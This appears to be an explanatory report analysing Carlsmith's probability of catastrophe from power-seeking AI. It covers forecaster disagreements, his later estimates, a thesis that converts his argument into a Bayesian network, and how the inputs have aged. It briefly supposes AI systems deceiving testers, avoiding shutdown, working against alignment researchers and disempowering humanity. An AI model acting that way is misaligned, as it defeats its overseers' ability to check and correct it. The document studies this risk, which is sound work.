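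When a question has a 2070 or 2100 deadline, a disagreement about pace therefore looks like a disagreement about whether AI is dangerous. The Good Judgment answers of 1% by 2070 and 6% by 2200 fit this pattern, although the second figure also assumes AGI.

The other sources of disagreement correspond roughly to Carlsmith's later premises. The groups differed over how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would be hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond to danger. These disagreements came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from cases in which the arrival of a more intelligent species drove others extinct, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The worried group also gave more weight to multi-step arguments,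 which the sceptics doubted were much use for forecasting.

One commenter sided with the sceptics, saying that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that an argument's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against it. Another thought the two groups argued differently because of their positions, since anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. On that view, the worried group's multi-step arguments reveal nothing special about how its members think.

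### Carlsmith's later estimates

In March 2023, Carlsmith announced a version of his report less than half as long as the original, for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press book co-edited by Thorstad. Thorstad had given the lowest estimate of all the reviewers. The short version makes the same basic case, and Carlsmith still put the risk at more than 10% by 2070.

Carlsmith restated his view in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy to work at the AI company Anthropic on the intended character of its models. He wrote that the technology such companies are building had a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" of destroying humanity's future. He gave no deadline or premise values, and his statement was not limited to power-seeking systems. "Double-digit" covers everything from 10% to 99%, so the statement is consistent with his 2022 figure but does not show whether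 his estimate had changed since.

In 2021, part of his optimism about alignment came from having fifty years for research. By 2025 he thought no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew of was to get lucky or have AI systems solve the problem. Getting lucky would mean that people can align very capable systems without a rapid advance in scientific understanding. Otherwise, researchers would need to make enormous progress in a field where the worst failures allow no second attempt, while relying on AI systems whose work they increasingly could not check and which might be working against them. He said that thinking this through in detail had made him more pessimistic.

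These remarks are mostly about alignment difficulty, which he had put at 40%, and the chance of correcting failures, which the next two premises depend on. They suggest that he would now assign higher probabilities to some of these premises, but he has not published new estimates.

Carlsmith's new job at Anthropic gives readers a reason to scrutinize his views. He raised the issue himself, including how holding the company's shares might affect him. He also thought he was substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person there.

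### A Bayesian network built from Carlsmith's text

People had to build the 2023 Analytica model's diagram and choose its inputs. In his master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) tried to have language models do most of that work. He chose Carlsmith's argument as his main complex example because its premises come with explicit probabilities and reasons, and the dependencies between them are clear (chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations*).

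Meyer's system, *AMTAIR*, turns a text into a Bayesian network. This is a diagram in which each claim is a node, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. A claim with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities. The system works in two stages:

1. A language model reads the text and lists the main claims and which ones influence which others. A person can check this structure before any numbers enter it.
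2. The software writes a question for every probability that the network needs, and the language model looks for the answers in the text. Where the author gives no number, it has to interpret words such as "likely".

The system's weak point is interpreting words. In Meyer's simplest example, the text says that people usually don't run the sprinkler when it rains, and the system turns this into a 1% chance that the sprinkler is on. Most readers would probably accept 10% as well. A tenfold change in the probability of one step in Carlsmith's chain would change the final product tenfold. Meyer left comprehensive validation of this interpretation step to future work, and noted that separate runs might extract slightly different structures or probabilities from the same text.

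A network also needs numbers that Carlsmith never supplied, because it requires a probability for each claim when the earlier ones are false. These numbers could help address the complaint that the chain misses some routes to catastrophe. In one of Meyer's illustrations, the chance of catastrophe is 65% if AI systems seek power and 0.1% if they don't. But where an author leaves a gap, Meyer's method fills it with the least informative value, which is 50% for a yes-or-no event. If the software did this for the chance of catastrophe without disempowerment, Carlsmith's 5% would become about 52%.

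The *Discussion* chapter gives the risk as 5% under Carlsmith's assumptions, so the network reproduced his 2021 answer and any such gaps must have been filled with values near zero. This match is a useful check of the software, but it adds no evidence about the risk. Meyer says the framework can use distributions instead of single probabilities, but the 5% is a single probability, so it doesn't advance the arguments about averages and correlation beyond the Analytica model.

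### How the inputs have aged

The answers on timelines are the most out of date. When Carlsmith gave his 65%, forecasters on Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI, which the site defines by performance on a set of tests, in 2038. By September 2023 their median date was 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. The tests do not require a system to plan or to understand its own situation, so passing them would not make it an APS system. Still, the 10% chance of APS systems by 2070 that Wallace gave in his review and the 5% that one superforecaster gave in 2022 are much harder to defend now.

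Updating only the timelines premise has a limited effect. Setting every answer on it to 100% would raise the average of the reviewers' products from 11.2% to 16.0%, and the average of the superforecasters' products from 1.5% to 2.0%. These calculations hold the other answers fixed, although earlier APS systems would also leave less time for alignment work.

The incentives premise is also less doubtful than it was in 2021. In 2025 Carlsmith described several companies as aiming for superintelligence, under commercial and geopolitical pressure that he called unprecedented. He had put the premise at 80% because modular systems might turn out to be good enough. They still might, but raising the premise to 100% increases the 2021 result by only a quarter.

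Evidence of misaligned behaviour is harder to convert into a probability. If testers catch a system deceiving them or avoiding shutdown, this should raise the estimate for alignment difficulty because it shows that training can produce such behaviour, but also lower it because it shows that tests can expose the behaviour before deployment. The kind of finding that Rosenberg and colleagues' participants chose as a crux would mainly show what AI systems can do, not how often deployed systems would use those abilities against people.

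No AI system has yet caused close to a trillion dollars of damage. That is weak evidence against the fourth premise, which concerns APS systems and covers the period to 2070. Smaller incidents can still be informative, because Carlsmith's optimism about this premise rested largely on warning shots. How companies and governments respond to such incidents bears on both this premise and the disempowerment premise.

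Direct evidence about disempowerment would come too late to be useful, and no event can settle whether losing power to AI would be a catastrophe, since that depends on what people value. The superforecasters and Carlsmith also disagreed most on these premises. If events made the first three premises certain and changed nothing else, Carlsmith's 2021 figure would rise from 5% to 25%, and the product of the superforecasters' final medians would rise from 0.2% to 0.5%.
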